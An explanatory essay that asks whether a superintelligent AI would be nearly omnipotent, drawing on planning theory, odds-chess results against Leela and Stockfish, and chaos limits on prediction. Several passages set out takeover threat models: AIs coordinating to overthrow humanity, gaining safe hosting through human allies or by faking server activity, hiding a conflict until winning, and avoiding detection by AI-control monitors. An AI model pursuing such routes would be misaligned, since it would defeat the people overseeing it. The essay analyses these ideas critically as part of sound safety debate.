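# Is a Superintelligent AI Nearly Omnipotent? Uncertain Plans, Fallback Routes and What an AI Can Achieve

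## What it means to call an AI nearly omnipotent

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task but is still subject to the laws of physics. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone will build one, whether its goals would conflict with human goals, and whether humans could stop it. Some arguments for catastrophe read as though they assume near-omnipotence, meaning that a superintelligence would succeed at practically anything it attempted against human opposition. Critics think this assumption is false, or at least that nobody has argued for it. Several of the writers they criticize deny holding it.

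The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the current term. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* traces the usual definition, a system better than humans in practically every field that matters, to that book. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more careful definition in *Superintelligent*, a reference page last updated in 2016. He grades performance in a field from subhuman up to "strongly superhuman" (better than all humans by a significant margin) and "optimal" (impossible to do better), and a superintelligence has to reach one of those top two grades in every cognitive field. He needs the "optimal" grade because humans already do some tasks perfectly. For example, a careful adult never loses at tic-tac-toe, so a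 superintelligence that keeps to the rules can only draw.

### Omniscience and omnipotence

Omniscience is knowledge of every fact, including facts about the future. The classic scientific picture of it is from 1814, when Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could calculate the whole past and future from them. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this picture to explain why someone might expect unlimited intelligence to bring unlimited power. If the world is that predictable, a good enough mind can exploit the regularity anywhere. They define superintelligence as having as much cognitive ability, memory and computing power as one likes, so that any limit they find will also apply to weaker systems. They then argue that chaos, the rapid growth of tiny uncertainties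 in systems such as the weather, prevents even a superintelligence from predicting some of the future.

An AI could be far more capable than humans without being omniscient. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* at the forum LessWrong illustrated this with an imagined AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually clever people, each running at a hundred times human speed. There would still be a great deal that such an AI didn't know.

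The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* distinguishes two senses of the term. In the absolute sense, which Descartes seems to have accepted, an omnipotent being can bring about any state of affairs, including impossible ones. Aquinas and Maimonides thought this incoherent, since nobody could make a shapeless cube. In the comparative sense, a being is omnipotent if no possible being could have more overall power, even if there are things it cannot do. Being able to do infinitely many things is not enough in either sense. An agent that could move a feather into any of infinitely many positions but could not move a boulder would not be omnipotent.

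The same entry treats power as ability plus opportunity. By that definition, a superintelligence on a sealed computer, with no network and nobody willing to help it, might have extraordinary abilities but little power. Katja Grace (2022) makes a similar argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparable). She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of the difference comes from accumulated knowledge and from living in a society that trades and coordinates. An AI's power would likewise depend on whether people listen to it, pay it and give it rights. Grace does not think this favours humans much, because she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge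 and at coordinating.

### Three claims that people run together

When people say that a superintelligence "could do anything", they may mean that it can do literally anything, that it can do anything physically possible, or that it can defeat humanity in a conflict. Each claim implies the next, given that defeating humanity is physically possible, but the weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. Showing that an AI cannot violate conservation of energy, for example, does not show that it could not defeat humanity.

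Nobody prominent in the debate claims that an AI could do literally anything. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), describes some of the constraints. To act on the world, an AI needs a source of energy and a way to move that energy to where it will be used, and its heat engines cannot exceed the theoretical limit on efficiency.

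That an AI could do anything physically possible is more tempting, and it fails too. A win at tic-tac-toe is physically possible, since the opponent might blunder, but the superintelligence cannot make it happen by playing well. (As Yudkowsky points out, it might sabotage the opponent if it wanted the win badly enough. A limit that holds inside the rules of a game need not hold for a player who can leave them.)

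People also disagree about where the physical limits lie. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's (2025) account, sober people object that feats such as escaping from a computer with no network connection might be impossible, and speculators answer that a chimpanzee up a tree would feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders or helicopters. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who correctly guessed that a photograph of only blue sky came from Indonesia. Such cases are good evidence that people misjudge what skill can do, but they are no evidence that any particular feat, such as building microscopic machines from simple parts, is possible.

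Defeating humanity would take much less than near omnipotence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes AI systems that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, rather than superintelligent ones. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its makers could use the computing power that trained the first one to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population, before the copies have earned any money to rent more machines. Karnofsky grants that humans could make things harder for the AIs by trying to switch off the servers, but he thinks the AIs would probably find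 safe hosting, either by recruiting human allies or by faking what a company's own servers are doing.

The estimated number of AIs rests on one forecasting framework, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, and there is only a sketch of how those numbers would lead to victory. But whatever its flaws, the argument does not implicitly assume omnipotence, since it doesn't require an AI that foresees everything or can do all that physics allows.

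Karnofsky argues that an AI attack on humanity could succeed, and that this is reason enough to worry. Calling an AI nearly omnipotent is the stronger claim that it would succeed practically every time, at practically any goal. Someone could put the chance of human defeat at 30%, regard that as an emergency, and still reject near-omnipotence completely.

### How the picture takes hold

Michael Wulfsohn did research for AI Impacts, which also published Grace's list and Heninger and Johnson's essay. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) describes how the idea of a godlike AI affected his thinking. In the "god scenario", an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI, repeatedly and very fast) suddenly produces a machine that has complete power over humanity and then saves or destroys it. If asked, he would have put the probability at much less than 50%, but the scenario still dominated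 his thoughts. Futures in which humans kept control or progress took centuries felt less real to him, and he admits that he did not want them to be valid.

The idea captivated him mostly for personal reasons rather than because of arguments. He liked science fiction, valued intelligence as a personal quality, and first met the idea in an engaging post on the blog Wait But Why. His profession had accustomed him to worrying about unlikely but serious threats. The idea frightened him, and a funny video of a dog barking at its reflection became a grim analogy for humanity's future. The idea also thrilled him, much as Superman thrills an audience.

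Concrete work on other scenarios made the picture less compelling to him, as did conversations with Grace and the economist Robin Hanson, and even an *Economist* report, though he rejected most of its arguments against the danger. Replying to comments, he wrote that he had associated the picture with the assumption that a higher intelligence would have concepts no human could ever grasp, as animals can never grasp mathematics. Humans might instead be able to understand anything given enough time. He wrote that nobody knows which is true, but that for a while all his thinking had assumed the first.

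Wulfsohn suspected that many people in AI safety had felt the same pull, and he worried that it could distort decisions and put off the public. But he said he had no basis for concluding that it had caused errors, and he still considered the god scenario a real possibility. His account shows how someone can assign a scenario a modest probability and then think as if it were certain, though one person's introspection can't show how a whole field reasons. Stated estimates would not reveal this mistake. Heninger and Johnson cite his essay and agree that the possibility of superintelligence probably takes up too much thought.

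Other critics object more broadly to how people imagine AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* says that hopeful and fearful visions both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. The harshest version of the complaint is in the title of Internet of Bugs' *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*. Explaining why people believe something doesn't settle whether it is true.

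### What the accused writers claim

Heninger and Johnson write that people "often implicitly" assume a superintelligent AI would have practically unbounded power, but they don't name anyone who does. The people most likely to be accused of assuming this are more careful than Heninger and Johnson's claim suggests.

On the page that defines superintelligence, Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and could not obtain every describable outcome. He doubts, for example, that it could count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly. He adds that "bounded" does not mean "small", since a supernova is only finitely hot but a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it. Instead of omnipotence, he uses a relative standard called efficiency. An AI is efficient relative to humans if they cannot systematically predict its errors or name a plan that would serve its goals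 better than its own.

The same holds for the book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), judging by its online supplement. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* answers "very smart", with machines approaching physical limits. It supports this with a calculation about speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times, so a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike. The page offers this as an illustration of what physics permits. The wording on conflict is hedged. Strong superiority on just one or two dimensions "may suffice" for a decisive advantage, as the modest advantages of the Spanish conquistadors did. According to the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the printed chapter answers the objection that a superintelligence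 can't break the laws of physics.

That chapter is titled "We'd Lose", though, and the book's title has no "probably" in it. A reviewer in *Book Review*, who otherwise agrees with the book, would add one before "dies". According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what its makers intended) would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. So Yudkowsky and Soares do not assume that an AI would be omnipotent, but they are nearly certain that humanity would lose a contest with one, and that certainty needs separate support.

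Bostrom's case is similar. He gives his imagined AI "cognitive superpowers" such as hacking, manipulation and technological research, and in one scenario tiny factories all over the globe release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots at a pre-set time. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* objects that inventions on this scale take years of trial and error, as when Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for a light-bulb filament. Interviewed for that article, Bostrom acknowledged the difficulty but answered that a smarter designer would search a huge space of designs and choose one that would work despite what it did not know, like toy bricks that click into place without measuring. The AI would then plan around its uncertainty, but whether such designs exist for a given task is an empirical question.

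### The argument in four steps

What remains in dispute is an argument from superior intelligence to near-certain success. Assessing it takes three notions from probability theory.

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). A fair die shows a six with probability 1/6, or about 17%. When someone can try a plan only once, there are no repeated attempts to count, so a figure such as 90% expresses a degree of confidence that the plan will work.

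The expected value of a choice is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A person who maximises expected value would choose a coin toss for £100 over a certain £40, even though the toss pays nothing half the time, because its expected value is 0.5 × £100 + 0.5 × £0 = £50.

Two events are independent if one happening doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their individual probabilities. For example, if two alarm clocks each fail one morning in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one in a hundred, mornings. If both run off the mains and fail only in power cuts, they always fail together, one morning in ten, so the second clock provides no extra protection.

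The argument, which is a reconstruction and not any one author's wording, then runs as follows, with the main objection after each step.

1. A superintelligence predicts the results of its actions with very high probability. *Objection:* in chaotic systems small errors grow until no amount of intelligence can forecast the details.
2. It picks the best plan. *Objection:* the best plan available may still be an unlikely one, if every alternative is worse.
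3. If the plan fails, it has others. *Objection:* a single failure, such as an attempt that humans detect, can close the other routes at the same time.
4. So it almost certainly gets what it wants. *Objection:* small chances of failure accumulate over a long plan, and, as Grace argues, greater intelligence need not outweigh the money, allies and social standing that an opponent starts with.

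## The best available plan and the guaranteed outcome

An agent can pick the best plan available and still probably fail. A doctor may give the best treatment that exists for a disease, and four in five patients may still die. So even if a superintelligence would always choose the best plan, the plan might not work. Whether it works depends on how good the best plan is, and on what "best" means.

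### Efficiency

Yudkowsky uses the notion of efficiency to try to define what choosing well would mean for an AI much smarter than us. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on Arbital, a reference site he wrote for, splits the notion in two. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to a group of people, in some domain, if they cannot predict the direction in which its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient relative to them if its strategy always achieves at least as much expected utility as the best strategy they can think of. Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, so which strategy counts as better depends on the agent's own preferences, however strange.

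A superintelligence's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star might be far off, but nobody should expect to know in advance that it will be 10% too high. The AI could use any reasoning that led a person to predict that error, and lower its estimate to match.

Market prices are the closest thing we have to epistemically efficient estimates. Share prices are often wrong and sometimes crash, but anyone who claims to know repeatedly, a month ahead, which S&P 500 companies will rise or fall by 10% is almost certainly mistaken. Arbital recommends being at least as suspicious of someone who hopes to outguess an efficient AI as a believer in efficient markets would be of an uncle who boasts about his profits on General Motors.

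Instrumental efficiency works as a rule for arguing about what an AI would do. Suppose someone predicts that an AI that wants only paperclips would follow plan X, and a listener thinks of a plan Y that seems to make more paperclips. The AI will not overlook something that a person noticed in five minutes, so either it will not follow X, or Y has a flaw that the listener missed, or X is better than it looks.

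Nothing today passes this test across the whole real world. Markets don't choose plans, so nobody can pay a market a hundred million dollars to design a nuclear power plant and be confident that no engineer could name a better design. Companies choose plans, but a company's share price often rises when it sacks its chief executive or corrects a mistake that outsiders noticed years before. Chess programs pass the test only relative to weaker players. An ordinary person should assume that a modern program's odd move is good, but a grandmaster with hours to think might be right to call it a mistake.

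*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives examples of such mistakes. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is rated more than 800 points higher than any human has ever been. But it misjudges some "fortresses", positions where one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. A beginner can see that neither side will make progress. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for the side with more pieces until its calculation gets close to the draw that the rules impose after fifty moves without progress. Leela Chess Zero, a rival program built on a neural network, does no better in these positions.

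A commenter below the Arbital page offered a short proof that every superintelligence is efficient, but the proof only works if being better at a task overall means being better in every instance. The commenter argued that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at every cognitive task, including predicting its own errors. So if a human could predict an error, the superintelligence could too, and it would correct it. But Stockfish judges chess positions far better than any human does, and humans can still catch some of its errors.

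Another commenter objected that few arguments about dangerous AI need an assumption as strong as efficiency. Most of them concern systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, they said, and a system that is smarter in every way poses the same kind of safety problem. Someone replied that efficiency is indeed "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered", but defended it as a short answer to people who expect a very capable AI to miss something obvious. The objection seems right. Stockfish beats every human from the normal starting position, yet the fortresses show that it isn't efficient relative to every human.

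Even a fully efficient AI might fail most of the time, because efficiency is only measured relative to us. Suppose an AI wants something it will either get or not get, and the best plan any human can think of has a 10% chance of working. An efficient AI will choose a plan with at least a 10% chance. It may do far better if there are good plans that no human has imagined, but efficiency doesn't guarantee that such plans exist.

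### What counts as a good plan

Computer scientists who study planning have exact terms for how good a plan is. They usually model planning problems as Markov decision processes. Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi (2013), in *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes*, define a Markov decision process as a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state, given the current state and action. A strategy is a rule that chooses actions based on everything that has happened so far.

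If the agent either reaches a goal or doesn't, a natural way to score a strategy is by the probability that it gets there. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, use the name MaxProb for the problem of finding the highest such probability. They give every goal state the value 1 and every lost state, where the agent has no moves left, the value 0. The value of any other state *s* is

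V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, t) × V(t)

where P(s, a, t) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to state *t*, and the sum runs over all the states *t*. In words, the agent averages the values of the states that might come next, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average.

Steinmetz and his co-authors study this problem because in many situations no strategy is guaranteed to avoid a dead end. One of their test cases is a simulated attack on a computer network. The attacker can try each exploit only once, because a second try on the same network would give the same result, so it eventually runs out of exploits. Even an optimal attacker may have only a small chance of reaching its target, such as a server with customer data. A defender can then ask whether that chance is more than 1%.

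A plan can be optimal by one measure but not by another. Suppose Route A yields 100 with probability 0.95 and otherwise nothing, while Route B always yields 90. The expected value of A is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so an agent that maximises expected value takes A. It has a one in twenty chance of getting nothing, but that outcome wouldn't mean it had chosen wrongly. An agent that wants the best possible chance of getting at least 90 takes B, and an agent that dislikes risk might too.

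*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) and *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (2016) illustrate the same point with a commuter who can get to work by car, train or bicycle. The car is fastest on average, at 33 minutes, but one day in ten heavy traffic stretches the trip to 71. The train gets the commuter to work in 37 minutes nine days in ten. When it is late, nine times in ten it comes within another three minutes. A commuter who waits for the train therefore arrives within 40 minutes with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, but in the worst case the delays never end. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes. The best plan depends on whether the commuter wants the lowest average time, has a meeting in 40 minutes, or needs a guaranteed arrival time.

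The commuter can also combine the two plans by trying for the train and going home for the bicycle after three delays in a row. This guarantees arrival within an hour and is faster on average than always cycling. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) studies how to find such strategies in general. It points out that maximising the expected payoff alone does not guarantee anything about an individual outcome.

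### Sure and almost sure

Doyen and his co-authors distinguish between sure and almost-sure success. A strategy succeeds surely if every possible course of events under it reaches the goal. It succeeds almost surely if it reaches the goal with probability 1.

An agent that can keep trying may succeed almost surely, meaning with probability 1, without succeeding surely. Suppose Route C succeeds half the time and otherwise puts the agent back at the start with nothing lost. The chance of ten failures in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the agent succeeds within ten tries about 99.9% of the time. With no deadline, it succeeds almost surely but not surely, because an endless run of failures is possible even though it has probability zero. A deadline limits the number of tries and so leaves some probability of failure, which means the agent no longer succeeds almost surely.

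Route C is so reliable because every failure leads back to the start. Suppose instead that each try succeeds with probability 0.5, returns the agent to the start with probability 0.4, and ends its chances for good with probability 0.1. If V is the chance of eventual success, then V = 0.5 + 0.4V, so V = 5/6, or about 83%, even with unlimited retries.

Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, classify plans in a similar way. A weak plan has some chance of reaching the goal, and a strong plan is guaranteed to reach it. A strong cyclic plan uses trial and error and may loop, but the goal always stays within reach, and if the plan ends, it ends at the goal. Route A is a weak plan for getting 100, Route B is a strong plan for getting 90, and the original Route C is strong cyclic. Traverso (1999), in *Strong Cyclic Planning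 Revisited*, had already defined strong cyclic plans formally, because many realistic tasks require repeated attempts.

A strong cyclic plan needs a world that is fair, meaning that an agent that repeats an action forever in the same situation will eventually see each of its possible results. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) contrasts fair actions with adversarial ones, which may give the agent the bad result every time. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes the difference in terms of games, where a strong plan wins against an adversary and a strong cyclic plan wins against nature. A burglar who keeps trying random combinations on an unattended safe will eventually open it, but may never do so if the first attempt prompts a guard to move the safe.

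An AI that tried to defeat humanity would face an adversary, so its victory would be guaranteed only if it had a strong plan, one that worked even against the best possible human response. People who think humans would almost certainly lose don't need to claim that such a plan exists. They can argue that humans would respond badly enough for a weak plan, one that the best response would defeat, to work nearly every time. They often compare this to playing chess against a computer.

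### Predicting that Stockfish will win

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a superintelligence to the chess engine Stockfish 17. A person would have to be at least as good at chess as Stockfish to predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will win. The page argues that a smarter AI's actions are likewise harder to predict, while its success in getting whatever it is steering towards is easier to predict.

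Someone can know the result of a chess game without knowing the moves that lead to it. According to the page, this is because the rules settle what follows from every move, but no player, including Stockfish, can work out all the consequences. When a much stronger player makes a surprising move, the surprise is evidence that the observer had missed something in the position.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the first half of this argument as a proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy allows that people could still do better than chance. He also quotes an example of a failure we can predict, which is that an agent should not be able to turn lead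 into gold with ordinary chemicals, however smart it is.

Confidence that Stockfish will win comes largely from its record. Chess players have Elo ratings, which turn past results into forecasts. A player whose rating is *d* points above an opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For an amateur rated 1100 against Stockfish 14, rated about 3549, the formula gives roughly one win in 1.3 million games.

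But chess ratings come from games in which both players start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had only a king and three pawns against a full set, anyone could predict that it would lose. The opponent's strength also matters. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reports that AlphaZero, a neural-network program far stronger than any human, lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. So greater skill makes victory predictable only when the starting position is good enough and the opponent is weak enough.

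### Chess without a queen

Odds games, in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing, test how far skill can make up for a large material disadvantage. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* takes a pawn to be worth about 200 Elo points and estimates that AlphaZero, rated about 3500, would play at about 1500 without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then have a 1,000-point advantage, which gives an expected score of 99.7% by the Elo formula.

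In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur reports games against Stockfish 14 that seemed to confirm this. With Stockfish missing its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten by avoiding big blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1), the game starts at 39 points against 30. After both sides trade all their bishops and knights, it is 27 against 18, so the human's advantage has grown from 30% to 50% and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The handicap had to be large, though. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, the amateur lost about 20 games before managing a draw and needed about 30 more to get a win.

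Then volunteers built versions of Leela specifically for odds games, and these did much better. Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the strongest reply. This is poor guidance for a player who is a queen down, since every move loses against perfect replies. Leela's odds versions use networks trained against programs that imitate human players, so they can steer towards positions where people tend to make mistakes. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that, in the earlier versions, searching more positions before each move helped only up to about 800 positions when Leela started without a queen and 10,000 when it started without a rook. Beyond that, Leela played more like an ordinary engine and its results got worse. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that with more search Leela found the refutations of its own best traps. A new search method fixed much of this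 and added about 150 Elo points against human players online.

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these programs on his home computers and has published many of the results. His *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* cites a survey of fast games without a queen on the chess website Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slow games without a rook, played for prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a contest where Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. In the table, "3+2" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

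| Engine's handicap | Engine and human's time | Human opponents | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Stockfish 14 | One amateur, about 1100 | Human won 9 of 10 | *When do brains beat brawn in chess* |
| Queen | Leela, 3+2 | Lichess players | Even score at a Lichess rating of 2767 (Leela White) or 2607 (Leela Black) | Kaufman |
| Queen for a knight | Leela, 3+1 | Mostly international masters and grandmasters, over 400 games | Only one player came out ahead, 20 to 14 | Leela Chess Zero |
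| Rook | Leela, 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714 | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | Leela, 90+30 | Players averaging 2166 | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 | Leela Chess Zero |

(Lichess ratings run higher than official ones. In the queen-for-knight games, Leela performed at about 2860 on the Lichess scale and 2582 on the official scale for fast games.)

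The forecast of a crushing win for the grandmaster was wrong for fast chess. Kaufman wrote that by December 2025 a human needed to be close to international master strength, the level just below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against Leela without its queen. The experiment with Stockfish had measured how well a program plays when nobody has prepared it for the task, so its result is only a minimum for what a better-prepared program could do.

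In a later review of the experiment, one reader recalled that commenters had already suggested two reasons why Stockfish was far from optimal in these games. It had never trained on positions where it starts a queen down, and it looked for the best move against perfect play instead of exploiting human weakness. Leela's special training addressed both problems, so its success doesn't show which mattered more. Either way, the commenters could name a better plan than Stockfish's, so Stockfish was not instrumentally efficient relative to them in odds games.

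The handicap still allowed humans to win. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a fast-chess rating above 2700, beat Leela in the queen-for-knight contest. He had a losing record on his first day and credited his eventual success to practice against other Leela odds programs. Several other grandmasters tried and failed. Defeating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and it often played for closed positions where progress was hard without giving material back.

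Extra time helps the humans a lot. Against players with 90 minutes each, Leela without a rook performed at a rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in fast games against top grandmasters. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, a human rated about 2400 would score 50% against Leela when it plays without a rook, and a human rated about 2600 would do the same when it plays without a knight. Even with more time, the humans had to play very well to win. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela when it played without a rook had at least 97% accuracy, Lichess's measure of how closely a player's moves match an engine's evaluation, and some players lost with over 90%.

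The Jerusalem sample has only 31 games, and many of the players were young and probably better than their ratings. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that casual online games make Leela look stronger than it is, because people who start winning move on to a harder challenge while those who keep losing stay, and because people copy Leela's fast pace.

With a large enough handicap, even a near-beginner can win. One commenter, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, beat Leela on the tenth try when it played without its bishops and knights. The value of a handicap also depends on who receives it. Kaufman, quoted in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose it through a blunder.

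In planning theory's terms, Leela had only weak plans in these games. Without its queen, it could not force a win or even a draw against perfect play, and it won because its opponents made mistakes. Its plans still often worked well, depending on the opponent, the time control and the number of missing pieces. So a powerful agent can be a strong favourite from some objectively lost positions, but not necessarily from all of them.

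### Whether the world is like a chess game

*When do brains beat brawn in chess* argues that if humans discover a hostile AI early, the AI could have a huge advantage in intelligence while humans have a huge advantage in resources. The AI might depend on humans for electricity and computers while facing all the world's armies, and it would be hard to stop a missile already heading for its servers through intelligence alone. The essay leaves open how large an advantage humans would need, but says it would have to be much more than 30% more people, since human generals have won battles against far worse odds.

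Critics of the experiment doubt that we can learn much from chess either way. One reviewer called the analogy stretched at best and complained that the post gives little argument for it. Someone else pointed out that everybody already knows a weaker player can win with a big enough advantage. It is harder to say how big an advantage is needed to make up for a given gap in intelligence, and nobody has measured that outside games.

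Several differences between chess and the real world favour the AI. The amateur grants that the real world has secrets, new technology, betrayal, and far more possible strategies than a chessboard. Having more options probably helps the better planner. The near-beginner who beat Leela thought that superhuman search is much more powerful when there are many options to search, and that Leela was easy to contain once it had few pieces left. An AI with internet access would have more options than any chess player, although an AI confined to a single server might be more like Leela with two rooks and a king. An AI could also hide the contest until it was winning, whereas chess players know from the first move that they are opponents.

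Other differences favour humans. The prize rules for the Leela contests excluded anyone suspected of using a chess engine, but a real conflict has no such rule. A human with an extra queen and Stockfish's advice would be very hard to beat. The amateur suggests that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with humans might defeat a more intelligent one that doesn't. This would work only if the helpful AI really was on the humans' side.

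Leela also had a lot of practice. By December 2025 its odds versions had played over a million games on Lichess, where they could lose without consequence. An AI attempting a takeover might get only one try. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes researchers who work on AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. The researchers argue that human testers looking for holes in the safeguards can fail, learn and try again, but an AI that fails and gets caught is likely to be much worse off. But Leela learned a great deal from games against imitations of human players, and a superintelligence that could simulate people well might prepare in a similar way without alerting anyone. It would be much harder, though, to check a simulation of how governments and armies would respond than a simulation of a chess player.

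Humans did much better against Leela when they had longer to think, so an AI that could act within hours would have an advantage over us similar to Leela's in fast chess. If its plan needed months of construction or negotiation, humans would have longer to notice and respond.

Chess also leaves out chance. A player can calculate exactly what position a sequence of moves will produce. In the real world, weather, accidents and other events that neither side controls can disrupt a plan, and some of these may be impossible to forecast.

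## What chaos puts beyond prediction, and what control recovers

Laplace's imagined intelligence can calculate the whole future because it knows the present exactly. Real forecasters know the present only approximately, so how far ahead they can predict depends on how fast small errors grow. In some systems the errors hardly grow, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. In chaotic systems the errors grow exponentially, and a detailed forecast is soon no better than a guess.

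Heninger and Johnson use this to reply to Laplace. They leave open whether the laws of nature fix the future. Even if the laws do, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present doesn't give approximate knowledge of its distant future, and approximate knowledge is all anyone can get. Measuring devices have finite precision, computers make rounding errors, and outside forces disturb every system a little. Heat makes molecules jostle at random, and quantum effects add uncertainty at the smallest scales. A superintelligence could reduce some of these errors but not remove them all.

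### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster's initial error is d₀. In a chaotic system the error grows, while it is still small, roughly as

d(t) = d₀ × e^(kt)

where *t* is time, *e* is about 2.718, and *k* (the Lyapunov exponent) sets the speed of growth. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance D, which depends on what the forecaster needs to know. The time at which this happens is the prediction horizon, T. Setting d₀ × e^(kT) equal to D and taking logarithms gives

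T = (1/k) × ln(D/d₀)

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the same formula with one extra constant.

Better measurement extends the forecast horizon very little, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision. Cutting the initial error by a factor of 1,000 adds about 6.9/k to the horizon, and cutting it by another factor of 1,000 adds the same amount again. A forecaster whose initial error is one thousandth of the tolerance has to reduce it to one millionth to double the horizon.

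*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this with an equation in which each second's value is the square of the previous value, minus 1.9. A forecaster whose initial error is one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom) loses track after 49 seconds. With measurements a million times more precise, the forecaster loses track after 74 seconds. Even measuring down to the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, makes the forecast last only about three times as long as the original 49 seconds.

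Whether such a horizon matters depends on how far ahead someone needs to predict. In the same paper's example of three bodies moving under gravity, an error of one ångström limits prediction to 1,865 seconds. The slow churning of rock inside the Earth may also be chaotic, but AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) guesses that errors there take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably, so chaos would not restrict predictions on a human timescale.

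### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts also works through an example with an idealised pinball table that is flat and frictionless. The ball bounces between three disks arranged in a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps L between them are 5 cm.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d* when it reaches a disk. Because the disk is curved, the surface where the ball hits is tilted by at least d/R from where it should have hit. Reflection doubles this angle, so the ball leaves off course by at least 2d/R. When it reaches the next disk, its path is off by at least 2Ld/R, which is 5d, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

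After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball expected to hit the middle of a disk could miss it. The table applies the same fivefold growth to other initial errors. The initial error in each row is a thousand times smaller than in the row above, which extends the prediction by about four bounces.

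| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres (about a hair's width) | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about an atom's width) | 11.9 |
| 0.1 picometres | 16.2 |

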